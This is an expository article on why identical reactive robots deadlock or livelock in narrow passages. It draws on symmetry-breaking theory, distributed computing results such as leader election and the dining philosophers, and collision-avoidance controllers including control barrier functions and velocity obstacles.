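# Deadlock between reactive agents in a narrow passage, and what planning and communication add

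## Two agents and one passage: the problem and the argument

A deadlock in a narrow passage is a standstill in which two agents need the same stretch of space and each waits for the other to clear it. In the simplest case, two identical robots meet head-on in a corridor one robot wide, and neither can reach its destination unless one makes room. People routinely resolve such encounters in doorways and hallways, usually by slightly changing their pace. Robots that choose their actions based only on what they sense at that moment often stand still, dodge back and forth or collide. The problem occurs wherever several robots share a tight space, such as a warehouse aisle, a doorway or a corridor intersection.

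An agent, in this field, is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a wheeled robot, a simulated car, or a token that a program moves on a grid. Its policy is the rule that maps what it senses, and anything it remembers, to an action. A memoryless policy uses only the present observation. A reactive agent chooses each action from what it senses now, without working out future steps. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, borrows this category from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge and includes in it robots trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score). A reactive agent can therefore be sophisticated, such as a large neural network that turns a camera image straight into a steering command.

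A planning agent works out several steps before taking the first, and its planning horizon is the number of steps it works out. A joint plan fixes the moves of all the agents together.

### A corridor of five cells

A small example contains most of the difficulty. Its rules come from multi-agent path finding, the study of how to compute collision-free paths for several agents on a shared map, usually a grid with discrete time steps. *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* (2021) describes the standard version. At every time step, each agent either moves to an adjacent cell or waits. Two agents may not occupy the same cell at the same time or swap cells in a single time step.

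The passage is a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. A recess that opens only onto cell 3 gives one agent a place to stand while the other passes. Agent A starts in cell 1 and must reach cell 5, and agent B starts in cell 5 and must reach cell 1. Either agent would need four steps if it were alone in the passage.

Both agents now follow the same reactive policy: each steps to the next cell towards its goal if that cell is free, and otherwise waits. After one step, A is in cell 2 and B is in cell 4, with cell 3 empty between them. Both need cell 3 next, and they collide if both enter it. To prevent this, a designer might add a rule that an agent never enters a cell the other could enter in the same step. Both agents then wait. Because their situation is unchanged at the next step, the same policy makes them wait again, and they never move.

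This is a tie between agents in a symmetric state, which means that the situation looks the same to each of them. Each has a free cell ahead with a recess off it, another agent beyond that cell, and a goal three cells away. The recess is on A's left and B's right, but the example assumes agents that sense distances along the corridor and cannot tell left from right. Symmetry breaking is anything that gives two agents in a symmetric state different actions, and nothing in this corridor does that. Müller finds an early version of this problem in the work of the philosopher al-Ghazālī, who wrote around 1095 of a thirsty man with two identical glasses of water and no reason to take one rather than the other. That example involves one agent with identical options, while the corridor involves two identical agents.

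The passage itself is perfectly usable, as this solution shows:

| After step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 1 | cell 5 |
| 1 | cell 2 | cell 4 |
| 2 | cell 3 | cell 4 (waits) |
| 3 | recess | cell 3 |
| 4 | cell 3 | cell 2 |
| 5 | cell 4 | cell 1 (goal) |
| 6 | cell 5 (goal) | cell 1 |

Both agents reach their goals after six time steps, while an agent alone needs four. No plan is faster, because one of the two has to use the recess, and going in and out adds two moves. The six-step count assumes that an agent may enter a cell in the same step in which the other leaves it. B enters cell 3 as A leaves, and A returns as B moves on. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019), which catalogues the variants of the problem, lists this as a "following conflict". Under rules that forbid following, the same manoeuvre takes eight steps.

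A mirror-image solution, in which B uses the recess and A waits, takes the same number of steps, and nothing on the grid favours either solution. Both agents must follow the same one. If both take A's role from the table, they collide in cell 3 at step 2. If both take B's role, they collide there one step later, or wait forever if each waits for the other to enter the recess.

The tie is only half of the problem. Over the course of the solution, A's distance from its goal is 4, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so A has to move away from its goal at the third step. An agent whose policy only takes steps towards the goal will never make that move. This short-sightedness causes deadlock even without the tie. If B sets off one step late, A reaches cell 3 unopposed and finds B in cell 4. The state is no longer symmetric, because A has a recess beside it and B has none. But A's policy still directs it to cell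 4 and B's policy directs it to cell 3, so both wait forever.

Two robots that arrive together at a doorway from different sides of an open room can also get stuck in a tie, even though neither would have to retreat. One only needs to let the other go first.

### What counts as a deadlock

Computer scientists studied deadlock before roboticists did, in programs that compete for disks, files and memory. In *System Deadlocks* (1971), Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani named four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to arise. They described the problem as a logical one and gave an example from traffic, in which four cars block one another around the edges of a square and the resource they compete for is the space a car occupies. Space is also the contested resource in the corridor when A stands in cell 3 and B in cell 4.

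- Mutual exclusion: a cell holds one agent at a time.
- Hold and wait: each agent keeps its own cell while it waits for the next one.
- No preemption: nobody lifts an agent out of its cell, and the agent does not give the cell up before it has the next one.
- Circular wait: A waits for the cell that B holds, and B waits for the cell that A holds.

The deadlock cannot occur if any one of the conditions is removed. Mutual exclusion has to stay, since two solid robots cannot share a cell. Coffman and colleagues describe remedies for the other three, and each has a counterpart in the corridor. First, a task can request everything it needs at once. A robot would then enter only when the whole corridor is free, which leaves much of the corridor empty. Second, all tasks can request resources in one fixed order. If every agent must take the cells in rising order, the corridor becomes one-way, and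 B has to find another route. Finally, a task that is refused a resource can release what it holds and ask again later.

That last remedy removes the "no preemption" condition. In a corridor, it means backing up, as when A steps into the recess and gives up cell 3 because it cannot have cell 4. Coffman and colleagues thought the method convenient only for resources whose state a system can easily save and restore, and in their diagrams of two programs running side by side, progress never goes backwards. Backing up is easier for robots, because a robot that retreats by one cell loses only two steps. Müller accordingly gives reversing or rerouting one of the robots as the standard way to recover once two have met in a narrow aisle.

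The four conditions do not quite fit the earlier standstill, with A in cell 2 and B in cell 4, because the contested cell 3 is free and neither agent is waiting for something the other holds. Roboticists still call it a deadlock. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) counts both mutual yielding and the freezing of an agent that judges every forward motion unsafe. In this wider sense, a deadlock is any standstill in which each agent waits for another and none can proceed under the policy it follows. Backing up resolves the face-to-face case but does not help with mutual yielding, where one agent has to go first.

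A livelock is continued movement that brings no agent past the other. Oracle's Java tutorials illustrate it with two people, Alphonse and Gaston, who meet in a corridor. Alphonse moves to his left to let Gaston by, but Gaston moves to his right, so they are still face to face. Both then move back the other way and block each other again. Agents in a corridor one cell wide cannot sidestep, but they can repeat the same pattern by moving back and forth. If both respond to the blockage by backing up, A returns to cell 1 and B to cell 5, both find the way clear, and both advance again. Backing up, which is meant to resolve a deadlock, therefore produces a livelock when two identical agents do it at the same time.

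Delay alone is harmless. In the solution above, B waits for one time step, and a person watching at that moment could not tell its wait from the start of a deadlock. For path-following robots on a grid, *From Drinking Philosophers to Asynchronous Path-Following Robots* (2020) defines deadlock as a configuration in which some robots short of their final cells choose to stop indefinitely. No experiment runs indefinitely, so experimenters set a time limit instead. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) defines deadlock as a robot short of its goal applying no control input for longer than a threshold, typically a few seconds. A robot that waits for a slow one to pass could also exceed that threshold, which is a reason to be wary of comparing deadlock rates between papers that use different limits.

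A collision is a different kind of failure from any of these. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formally defined liveness and showed that every property of a program's execution is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For agents in a passage, safety means that they never collide, and liveness means that each eventually reaches its goal. Deadlock and livelock violate liveness but not safety.

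Safety can conflict with progress, because robots that never move are perfectly safe. Engineers can secure safety with a control barrier function, a formula that limits a robot's velocity so that it never comes closer than a set distance to another robot, but a robot at rest also satisfies the formula. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, a survey by Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025), reports that roboticists often see most of the robots stay still for the sake of safety.

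### When individually best paths collide

This kind of encounter is called a social mini-game, a term which appears in the survey's title. Each agent has a best path, or several equally good ones, that it would take if it were alone. In a social mini-game, at least one pair of agents would occupy the same space for some stretch of time, whichever of their best paths they took. The usual settings are doorways, hallways and corridor crossings, and most cases involve two to four agents.

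The word "every" matters in that definition. In their 2023 paper, Chandra and colleagues give two cases that do not meet it. In one, the paths cross but the agents are never at the crossing at the same time. In the other, one agent has a second path that is just as good and avoids the conflict. The five-cell corridor meets the definition, at least if the agents are bodies that move continuously rather than hop from cell to cell. A and B each have a single shortest path, and both paths lead through cell 3 at the same moment. At least one agent must therefore do something other than what would be best for it alone.

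### The argument for foresight or communication

The usual case for giving such agents more than reactions has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The passage admits one agent at a time.
2. To pass, the agents must take different roles, and often one of them must give up ground.
3. Identical reactive agents cannot take different roles.
4. A reactive agent will not give up ground.

Therefore, agents that are to get through such a passage need anticipation or communication.

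If two agents fit through the passage together, there is no problem to solve. If only one fits at a time, the agents need different roles, though how different depends on the place. At a doorway, a difference in speed is enough. In 2023, Chandra and colleagues calculated this difference for two car-like robots of length *l* that approach a doorway at nearly the same speed, both at distance *d* from the point where they would collide. If neither is to leave its path, one robot has to cover *d* plus its own length *l* in the time the other covers *d*, so it must travel about 1 + *l*/*d* times as fast. That is a quarter faster from four robot lengths away and twice as fast from one length away, so robots that decide early which goes first hardly have to change speed.

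Two agents that meet head-on can't resolve the conflict by changing speed, because each agent's path runs through the other. One of them has to leave its path or go back along it. Sinhmar and colleagues present a controller that settles the order in which robots cross by adjusting only their speeds, without messages or predictions of what the neighbours will do. They prove that it avoids deadlock and livelock under stated conditions, but for direct head-on encounters they leave the robot to compute a new path.

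Identical reactive agents cannot take different roles, because the same rule applied to the same observation yields the same action. How widely this argument applies depends on how literally one takes "identical" and "the same", since real robots never stand in perfectly mirrored positions. Even so, researchers treat near-ties as a practical problem. Chandra and colleagues warn in their survey that local reactive methods can stall in head-on hallways and doorways unless something breaks the symmetry or sets priorities. The controller in their 2023 paper needs no central authority unless two robots have exactly the same speed, up to numerical precision. For that rare case, in which the argument predicts that the robots must communicate, they added a central auction where the robots bid for the right to go first.

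The premise that a reactive agent will not give up ground is weaker, because nothing in the definition of a reactive agent forbids a retreat. A designer could write the rule "if the way ahead is blocked and there is a recess beside you, step into it", and an agent could follow it without working out any future steps. The premise does fairly describe reactive agents as engineers usually build them, with a pull towards the goal and a push away from obstacles. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Relative Navigation in Unknown, Structurally Constrained Environments under Limited Communication* (2025) identifies choices that are safe locally but harmful globally as a key limitation of purely reactive approaches, and Sinhmar and colleagues likewise note that actions that are feasible and safe at the moment can still end in deadlock or livelock. An agent that plans can give up a step for a later gain, provided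 that its planning horizon extends far enough to include that gain.

Some engineers already build on this conclusion. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) describes a system in which each robot follows a learned reactive policy as long as that brings it closer to its goal. When progress stalls, the system draws a small grid around the robots involved, and a path-finding program computes a short joint plan for them. The robots carry out the plan in step, then return to their own policies. A design like this shows that a joint plan is enough to get robots out of a deadlock, but not that they need one.

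The premises do not establish that either. They allow agents that differ from one another, agents that toss a coin, and a convention, meaning a rule all agents know beforehand that settles who yields or on which side to pass. A convention is arguably communication that took place in advance, but a coin toss is neither communication nor foresight. The "or" in the conclusion is also a problem, because it joins remedies for two different faults. Two identical planners can both see that somebody must use the recess and both decide to use it. If A's policy never moves away from its goal, A will still stop in front of B even after the two agree by message that B goes first.

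## Why identical agents cannot break a tie

The premise that identical reactive agents cannot take different roles has a short proof by induction. If the two agents are in a symmetric state now, they will be in a symmetric state one time step later, and therefore at every step after that. The proof needs four assumptions:

- Identical policy: both agents follow the same rule.
- Determinism: the rule gives exactly one action for each combination of observation and memory, so there are no coin tosses.
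- Mirrored observations: in a symmetric state, each agent senses from its own side what the other senses from the opposite side.
- Simultaneous action: both agents choose their next move before either can see what the other is doing in that step.

### The proof on five cells

Folding the five-cell corridor at cell 3 puts cell 1 on cell 5 and cell 2 on cell 4, while cell 3 and the recess stay where they are. A state is symmetric if the fold puts A on top of B and both have the same contents in memory. The starting state is symmetric because A is in cell 1, B is in cell 5 and both memories are empty.

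In any symmetric state, the two agents sense and remember the same things. Since they follow the same deterministic policy, they choose the same action (forward, back, sideways or wait), as seen from their own side, and store the same thing in memory. Both moves take effect together, so A's new position is the mirror image of B's, and the new state is symmetric too.

The agents can't pass each other while their states remain symmetric. If A is in cell 3 or the recess, B is there too, and they have collided. Before passing, A and B can therefore only be in cells 1 and 5 or cells 2 and 4, and afterwards they would have to be in cells 5 and 1 or cells 4 and 2. To pass, A has to go from cell 2 to cell 4 through cell 3, where it would collide with B. The recess doesn't help, because the only way into it is through cell 3.

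So under any shared deterministic policy, either the agents collide or A stays in cells 1 and 2 forever while B stays in cells 4 and 5. The second outcome is a deadlock if the agents stop moving and a livelock if they keep moving back and forth.

The agents get stuck because they are identical, so the proof applies to reactive agents and to planners with any horizon. An agent that plans fifty steps ahead still chooses each action by a fixed rule from its observations and memory, so two identical planners get stuck in the same way. Messages alone don't help either, since A and B would send the same message at the same moment.

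Mirrored moves are harmless where the passage is wide enough for two agents side by side, because both can step to their own right and continue, as keep-right rules require.

### Electing a leader

Computer scientists encountered this obstacle in networks of identical computers. Their standard test is leader election, in which the processors must finish with exactly one of them marked as leader. For two robots at a corridor, this means deciding which goes first. The processors are anonymous, meaning they have no identification numbers, and they run the same program from the same starting state. *Leader Election*, a chapter of lecture notes, uses the same induction for a ring of such processors that work in synchronous rounds. In each round, they all send the same messages, receive the same messages and do the same computation, so they all end the round in the same state.

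Dana Angluin published the classic result in 1980. In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh retell her argument for a ring of four processors, in which the two opposite each other are always in the same state. If one becomes the leader, so does its opposite. The program therefore either produces two leaders or never finishes.

*Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, by Boldi, Shammah and colleagues, gives her theorem in its general form. No deterministic program can elect a leader in a network that is a "covering" of a smaller one. A covering is a map from the large network onto the small one that preserves each processor's immediate surroundings. A ring of six, for example, wraps twice around a ring of three, so each processor in the small ring stands for two in the large one, and those two always behave alike. It follows that no deterministic program can elect a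 leader in a ring with a composite number of processors.

The claim that two identical robots in a corridor cannot break a tie deterministically depends heavily on the assumption that they act simultaneously. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) summarises Angluin as having proved that anonymous processors cannot break symmetry deterministically, which is too broad for a pair of agents. *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks* (Kranakis, 1996) reports that in Angluin's own paper the processors of a complete network, where every two share a link, can choose a centre deterministically. Two linked processors are the smallest such network. Boldi and colleagues explain that in the usual asynchronous models only one processor acts at a time, and this asymmetry lets a pair elect a leader. If both act at every tick of a common clock,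 no deterministic program can do it.

### The dining philosophers

Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem is closer to the corridor because its agents compete for things that only one of them can hold. Several philosophers sit around a circular table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher thinks until hungry, then needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. They pick up one chopstick at a time and put both down after the meal. If they all get hungry together and each picks up the left chopstick, no chopsticks are left on the table, everybody waits for the right one, and all four of Coffman's conditions hold.

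Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no deterministic program for the dining philosophers problem is deadlock-free if the philosophers are identical and all start in the same state, and the chopsticks also all start in the same state. The proof assumes that the philosophers share no central memory or scheduler, that they do not talk to each other, and that only the two neighbours of a chopstick have access to it. Lehmann and Rabin call a program deadlock-free if, whenever somebody is hungry, somebody eventually eats.

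Their proof does not need simultaneous action. They let the philosophers act in turn around the table, one elementary action each, and argue that a round that starts in a symmetric state also ends in one. This is consistent with what Boldi and colleagues say about pairs, because the two cases differ in what the agents can observe. If the program's next action is to reach for the left chopstick, each philosopher finds it untouched, because the neighbour who shares it reaches for a different one. No philosopher's action affects what another finds in that round, so the result is the same as if they had all moved together. Taking turns breaks a tie only if the later agent can see what the earlier one did before choosing its own action.

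Lehmann and Rabin then solved the problem by having each hungry philosopher toss a coin to choose the left or right chopstick. The philosopher waits for that chopstick and lifts it. If the other chopstick is free, the philosopher takes it and eats. Otherwise the philosopher puts the first one down and tosses again. This avoids deadlock with probability one, even if a hostile scheduler decides who acts when and can use the results of all past tosses. They presented the problem as the first that randomised processors can solve but deterministic ones provably cannot.

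Without the coin, putting the chopstick down would not be enough. If identical philosophers all lift the left chopstick, find the right one taken, put the left one down and start again, they will repeat this forever, like two robots that keep backing out of a corridor together and driving back in.

The guarantee is also limited, because it ensures only that somebody eats. Lehmann and Rabin showed that a hostile schedule can starve all the philosophers but one. Their second program prevents this by having neighbours signal when they are hungry and keep track of who ate last. Starvation is hardly a concern for two robots that meet once, since the second can go as soon as the first is through. But at a doorway with robots streaming in from both sides, one side could wait indefinitely.

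### What each escape requires

Each of the four assumptions offers a way out of the tie, at a price.

The simplest remedy is to make the agents different. If every robot has a number, the lower number can go first. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) calls this the more direct remedy. Somebody has to assign the numbers beforehand, each robot has to learn the other's number, and both have to apply the same comparison. Boldi and colleagues accept that numbering processors is simple in practice, but they point out that identifiers can get lost or corrupted. It is also unclear how a network could assign them without outside help. Different policies must also be compatible, because two robots with entirely different software will both stand still if each is programmed to wait when there is a tie.

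Random choices can break the tie only if each agent has an independent source of randomness. Two robots that run the same random number generator from the same seed draw the same numbers and stay tied. Patil and colleagues tested identical agents in the XOR game, where two agents each pick one of two actions and succeed only if their picks differ. Agents that always took the action their shared policy rated highest never succeeded, and agents that sampled from the policy succeeded half the time. Agents that used the method Patil and colleagues propose succeeded every time. In this method, each agent draws a random number, all the agents see all the numbers, and the order of the numbers determines who does what.

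The perfect score therefore required communication as well as chance. Patil and colleagues also prove that when two identical agents exchange *k* random bits each, their best possible chance of breaking the tie in one attempt is 1 − 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, which is one half with a single bit and 99.9% with ten. Agents that can't exchange anything have to toss again after every failure, which is acceptable if a failure means waiting a moment longer but not if it means a collision.

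Observations are no longer mirrored once the agents can sense something that looks different from the two ends, such as the recess in the five-cell corridor. If the agents can tell left from right, the rule "whoever has the recess on the left goes in" breaks the tie with a single shared policy, without randomness or messages. Both agents need to sense the feature reliably, and the rule has to use it to assign them opposite roles.

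A feature of the surroundings can also disappear when the surroundings change, and Patil and colleagues have some evidence of this. In a foraging game in which food reappears at random places, their agents did about as well without the random ranking as with it, since the scattered food already gave each agent a different view. In a simulated battle, agents without the ranking won every fight in the scenario they had trained on and none in a larger one. Agents with the ranking won 83% of fights in the training scenario and 50% in the larger one. One pair of battle scenarios is weak evidence about corridors, but it suggests that a team can come to depend on differences that are missing from its next location.

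The last way to break the tie is for the agents to act one after the other, which works only if the later agent sees the earlier one's move in time. If A starts a tenth of a second before B, but B needs two tenths to register that A is moving, they might as well have started together. The surroundings can also impose an order. *On the Self-stabilization of Mobile Robots in Graphs* (Blin, Potop-Butucaru and Tixeuil, 2007) considers two identical deterministic agents at opposite ends of a link that carries traffic both ways at once. The agents can swap ends and still be mirror images, so they can never acquire different names. The paper gives a deterministic program that does assign different names in tree-shaped networks whose links carry traffic in only one direction at a time and whose nodes run the programs of visiting agents one after another. A corridor resembles such a link, but it would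 need a gate or a traffic light to let one robot in and hold the other back.

Even then, taking turns removes the tie, but the agents still end up face to face if their policy only moves them towards the goal, as they do when B starts late in the five-cell corridor.

### Why memory does not help

Remembering how long they have been stuck does not help the agents get out, because identical histories produce identical memories. If a designer adds the rule "after three steps without progress, back up", both agents count to three together and both back up. The induction already covers agents with any amount of memory.

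The theorems confirm this even under generous assumptions. Blin and colleagues' result holds even if each agent has infinite memory and each node of the network has an infinite whiteboard for the agents to write on. *Plane Formation by Synchronous Mobile Robots without Chirality* (2017) makes the same argument for robots moving in three dimensions. If their memories start out identical, they are still identical after the first move, and the robots keep moving symmetrically. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) replaced the philosophers with language models and found that memory of earlier steps made no detectable difference there either.

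Memory can preserve a difference between the agents that came from somewhere else. Once a coin toss has decided that A yields, A can remember this for the whole detour into the recess. Without memory, A has to work out its role again at every step from what it senses at that moment.

### Ties that are not quite exact

The theorems are compatible with the fact that real robots are never in an exact tie. Boldi and colleagues themselves raise a version of this point as an objection, noting that if processors run at random speeds in continuous time, the probability that two events are exactly simultaneous is zero. But the lemma in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* establishes only that a symmetric deterministic system has at least one execution that stays symmetric, the one in which everything happens in step. With other timings the tie may break. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee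 of success, but they don't predict that every encounter will fail.

A small difference between the robots can help break the tie only if their policy responds to it. Suppose each robot stays out of the middle of the corridor while the other is within half a metre of the middle. Robots that are 40 and 41 centimetres from the middle will both wait, and so will robots at 20 and 45 centimetres. The robots therefore deadlock over a range of positions, most of them far from symmetric.

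If the policy responds gradually, a small difference between the robots has to grow before it can break the tie. Engineers can build a controller that doubles the robots' difference in distance at every step, which turns one millimetre into about 25 centimetres in eight steps. But an ordinary safety rule may well shrink the difference. If the robot that is ahead brakes harder because it is closer to the danger, the other catches up and the robots approach an exact tie.

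*Using Time to Break Symmetry* (Pelc and Yadav, 2018) shows how far apart the start times of two identical agents must be in a related problem. The agents are deterministic, have unlimited memory, and must meet after starting at different nodes of a network. If they start at the same time from symmetric positions, they never meet. If one starts later, they can meet if and only if the delay in rounds is at least the closest distance they could reach by following the same directions from their starting points. On a grid whose opposite edges join up, following the same directions never brings them closer, so agents ten steps apart need a delay of at least ten rounds. A delay of one step was enough to break the tie in the five-cell corridor because agents in a corridor can usually see each other, while Pelc and Yadav's agents notice each other only when they meet.

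The two agents must also agree on which of them the difference favours. Suppose the robot closer to the middle goes first, and A is closer by one centimetre. The error in each robot's measurement of this difference is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of two centimetres. Each robot has about a 69% chance of correctly judging which is closer, so they disagree in about 43% of encounters. In half of those cases both go, and in the other half both wait. If A were closer by six centimetres, they would disagree in only about 0.3% of encounters.

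The reading that breaks the tie also has to stay the same until the manoeuvre is finished. In *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) trained two identical robots with one shared, memoryless policy to give way in a corridor. In simulation, the robots did this reliably by using differences in velocity. On real robots, noise in the velocity estimates made the two keep switching which one gave way, and only five of ten runs finished within a minute.

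## How collision-avoidance controllers come to a standstill or a dance

Most reactive controllers for mobile robots compute a velocity in two stages. The robot first works out its preferred velocity, the one it would take if it were alone, which usually points straight at the goal. It then finds the safe velocity closest to the preferred one, drives at that velocity for a fraction of a second, and repeats both stages. Control barrier functions and velocity obstacles are two ways to define which velocities are safe. With either method, the robot checks whether a velocity leads to a collision but not whether it leads into a blockage.

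### The pull of the goal and the push of the constraint

A control barrier function starts from a number that measures how safe two robots are. *Why Does Symmetry Cause Deadlocks?* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2020) uses the squared distance between the robots minus the squared safe distance, *h* = *d*² − *s*². So *h* is positive while the robots are further apart than *s*, and zero when they are exactly *s* apart. The controller lets *h* shrink at a rate of at most γ*h*, where γ is a constant the designer chooses. The closer the robots get, the more slowly they may approach each other, so *h* never falls below zero.

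Each robot takes on half of this restriction. At every time step, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the velocity closest to its preferred velocity that satisfies its half. The preferred speed is the remaining distance to the goal, *g*, multiplied by a gain *k*. When two robots drive straight at each other, the restriction limits each one's speed to γ(*d*² − *s*²)/(4*d*), so each drives at its preferred speed or this limit, whichever is lower.

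The limit makes no difference until the robots are fairly close. It takes effect at a critical distance, where it equals the robot's preferred speed:

critical distance = 2*gk*/γ + √((2*gk*/γ)² + *s*²)

For a robot 10 units from its goal with a gain of 1, a γ of 10 and a safe distance of 1, the critical distance is 2 + √5, or about 4.24 units. At that gap, the preferred speed and the limit are both 10. As the robot gets closer to its goal, its preferred speed falls, and so does the critical distance.

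Grover and colleagues proved that two such robots always end in deadlock if they and their goals lie on one line and each robot's goal is beyond the other robot. The proof divides the robots' motion into three phases. Suppose A and B start 8 units apart, each 10 units from its goal, with the same γ and safe distance as before. A has a gain of 1 and B has 0.5, so A sets off twice as fast.

| Time | Gap between A and B | What happens |
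|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | Both drive at their preferred speeds |
| 0.39 | 3.05 | A reaches its critical distance and slows to the limit |
| 0.49 | 2.05 | B reaches its critical distance and slows to the limit |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | Both have almost stopped |

In the first phase, the robots are too far apart for the limit to matter. In the second, A brakes while B continues at its preferred speed. In the third, both drive at the limit, which is the same for both because it depends only on the gap. They approach each other at equal and ever lower speeds, and the gap shrinks towards the safe distance but never falls below it. A stops 5.7 units short of its goal, and B stops 7.3 units short of its own.

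A's greater urgency changes where the robots stop but doesn't prevent the deadlock. The theorem holds for any positive gains and any distances to the goals, as long as each robot's goal is beyond the other robot. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, explain this by an analogy with forces. The goal pulls on the robot, the safety constraint pushes it back, and in deadlock the two cancel out. The push is as strong as it needs to be to keep the robot from coming too close, so a stronger pull towards the goal produces a stronger push back.

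A and B differ and still get stuck, so this deadlock is not a tie between identical agents. A would get stuck even if B were a post, because it would approach under the same speed limit and stop at the safe distance. Like al-Ghazālī's thirsty man between his two glasses, A could go either way around the post. But the pull and the push both act along the line to the goal, so the calculation produces no sideways velocity and A stays where it is.

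This model assumes that robots can change speed instantly, which real robots cannot do. The earlier *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019), by Grover and colleagues, analyses robots that control their acceleration. Its safety function compares the speed at which the robots are approaching each other with the highest speed from which they could still brake in time. Robots that approach each other fast therefore have to start braking from further away, but they deadlock in the same way, at rest exactly the safe distance apart with the pull and the push in balance.

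### What a sideways nudge changes and what walls take away

In open space, a small sideways displacement is usually enough to get two robots past each other. At the safe distance, the constraint prevents them from moving closer, but they can still slide around each other. If the line between the robots is slightly tilted from the line between their goals, the pull of the goals has a small sideways component. This increases the tilt, which in turn increases the sideways component. For two robots with equal gains, the tilt θ grows at the rate (*kG*/*s*) sin θ, where *G* is the distance between the two goals. In the example above *G* is 12, and if both gains are 1, a tilt of a tenth of a degree grows to a right angle in about 0.6 time units, which puts the robots side by side.

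The nudges have to move the robots relative to each other, for example by shifting each one to its own right, which lets them pass. If both robots shift by the same amount towards the same side of the room, the line between them stays parallel to the line between their goals, and they remain stuck.

Deadlock between two robots is rare in open space because any tilt away from perfect alignment grows. In their 2022 paper, Grover and colleagues proved that the deadlocked positions form a set of measure zero, which means that a randomly chosen pair of positions has zero probability of being one of them. This alone doesn't make deadlock rare, because robots could still be drawn into those positions, just as every marble in a bowl ends up at the lowest point, which also has measure zero. In their experiments with real wheeled robots, two robots got stuck only if they were perfectly aligned at the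 start. Sensor noise made this so hard to arrange that the researchers had to stage the deadlock by placing the robots in it.

Grover and colleagues proved that three robots with equal gains deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and have goals directly opposite. They also observed such a deadlock, without staging it, in real robots, whose positions are never exact. The number of ways a whole group can deadlock, counted by which robots are exactly the safe distance apart, grows quickly, from one for two robots to four for three and eighteen for four.

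A common remedy is to detect the standstill and add a small random velocity. Grover and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee an end to the deadlock, because the controller that caused it takes over again afterwards, and that the added velocity could make the robots collide. They prefer a fixed manoeuvre. Robots that have almost stopped away from their goals rotate around their common midpoint at exactly the safe distance until they have swapped places, then drive on. They proved that robots which do this reach their goals without getting stuck again.

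A narrow corridor leaves no room for such a rotation. Suppose two robots, each 0.8 metres wide, meet in a corridor 1.4 metres wide and must keep their centres at least one metre apart. Each centre can move sideways by at most 0.6 metres. If the robots start to slide around each other, they stop against opposite walls with their centres still 0.8 metres apart along the corridor. Neither can get past without hitting a wall or the other robot.

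The walls of this corridor make two robots stall wherever they start, whereas in open space they stall only if they are lined up exactly. A random nudge, which helps in open space, doesn't help here because the walls leave no room for the resulting tilt to grow.

One of the robots could still back up, but the optimisation never selects that. At the safe distance or beyond, standing still is always permitted, and it is always closer to the preferred velocity than reversing is. If the preferred velocity is one metre per second forwards, standing still differs from it by one metre per second, and reversing at half a metre per second differs by one and a half. The controller compares velocities only by how close they are to the velocity preferred at this moment, so it always chooses waiting over a retreat that would let both robots through in a few seconds.

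### Velocity obstacles and the shared swerve

The velocity obstacle method predicts collisions from the robots' current velocities. For robot A, the velocity obstacle of B is the set of velocities that would eventually make A hit B if B kept its current velocity. On a plot of velocities, this set is a cone with its tip at B's velocity. A chooses whichever velocity outside the cone takes it most directly towards its goal.

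The method was designed for obstacles that move without reacting, such as a cart on rails. If B uses it too, the assumption that B will keep its velocity is wrong, and both robots start to weave. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha show why in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (2008). Suppose A and B are approaching head-on in an open room and will just miss each other if they move apart sideways at a combined 0.4 metres per second. Each assumes that the other will go straight on, so each swerves at the full 0.4, and together they move apart at 0.8. At the next step, each finds that the other's swerve alone is enough to avoid the collision, so both return to their direct courses. This puts them back on a collision course, and the cycle repeats.

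The two robots weave even when they have chosen compatible sides from the start. Each changes course enough to avoid the collision by itself, then turns back when it detects that the other has done the same.

Van den Berg and colleagues have each robot make half of the correction. Each robot takes the average of its current velocity and a velocity outside the cone. In the example, both robots swerve at 0.2 metres per second, which adds up to the 0.4 they need. If either returned to its direct course, the total would fall to 0.2, so the direct course remains excluded and both keep swerving. The set of velocities that this rule excludes is the reciprocal velocity obstacle. The robots exchange no messages and need to sense only each other's position, velocity and shape, but each must assume that the other is making its half of the correction. The shares can be unequal, such as a third and two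 thirds, provided that they add up to one and both robots know which share is whose.

The guarantee against collisions and weaving depends on the robots passing each other on compatible sides. Van den Berg and colleagues proved that they will if each chooses the permitted velocity closest to its current one. But a robot that always stays close to its current velocity may never turn towards its goal. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues note in *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle* that robots therefore typically choose the permitted velocity closest to their preferred one, so the proof no longer applies. A third robot can also make the proof inapplicable by blocking the velocity that one of the pair would otherwise have taken. The two may then choose sides that put them in each other's way, switch, and block each other again. Snape and colleagues show that in extreme cases this oscillation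 is stable and continues forever.

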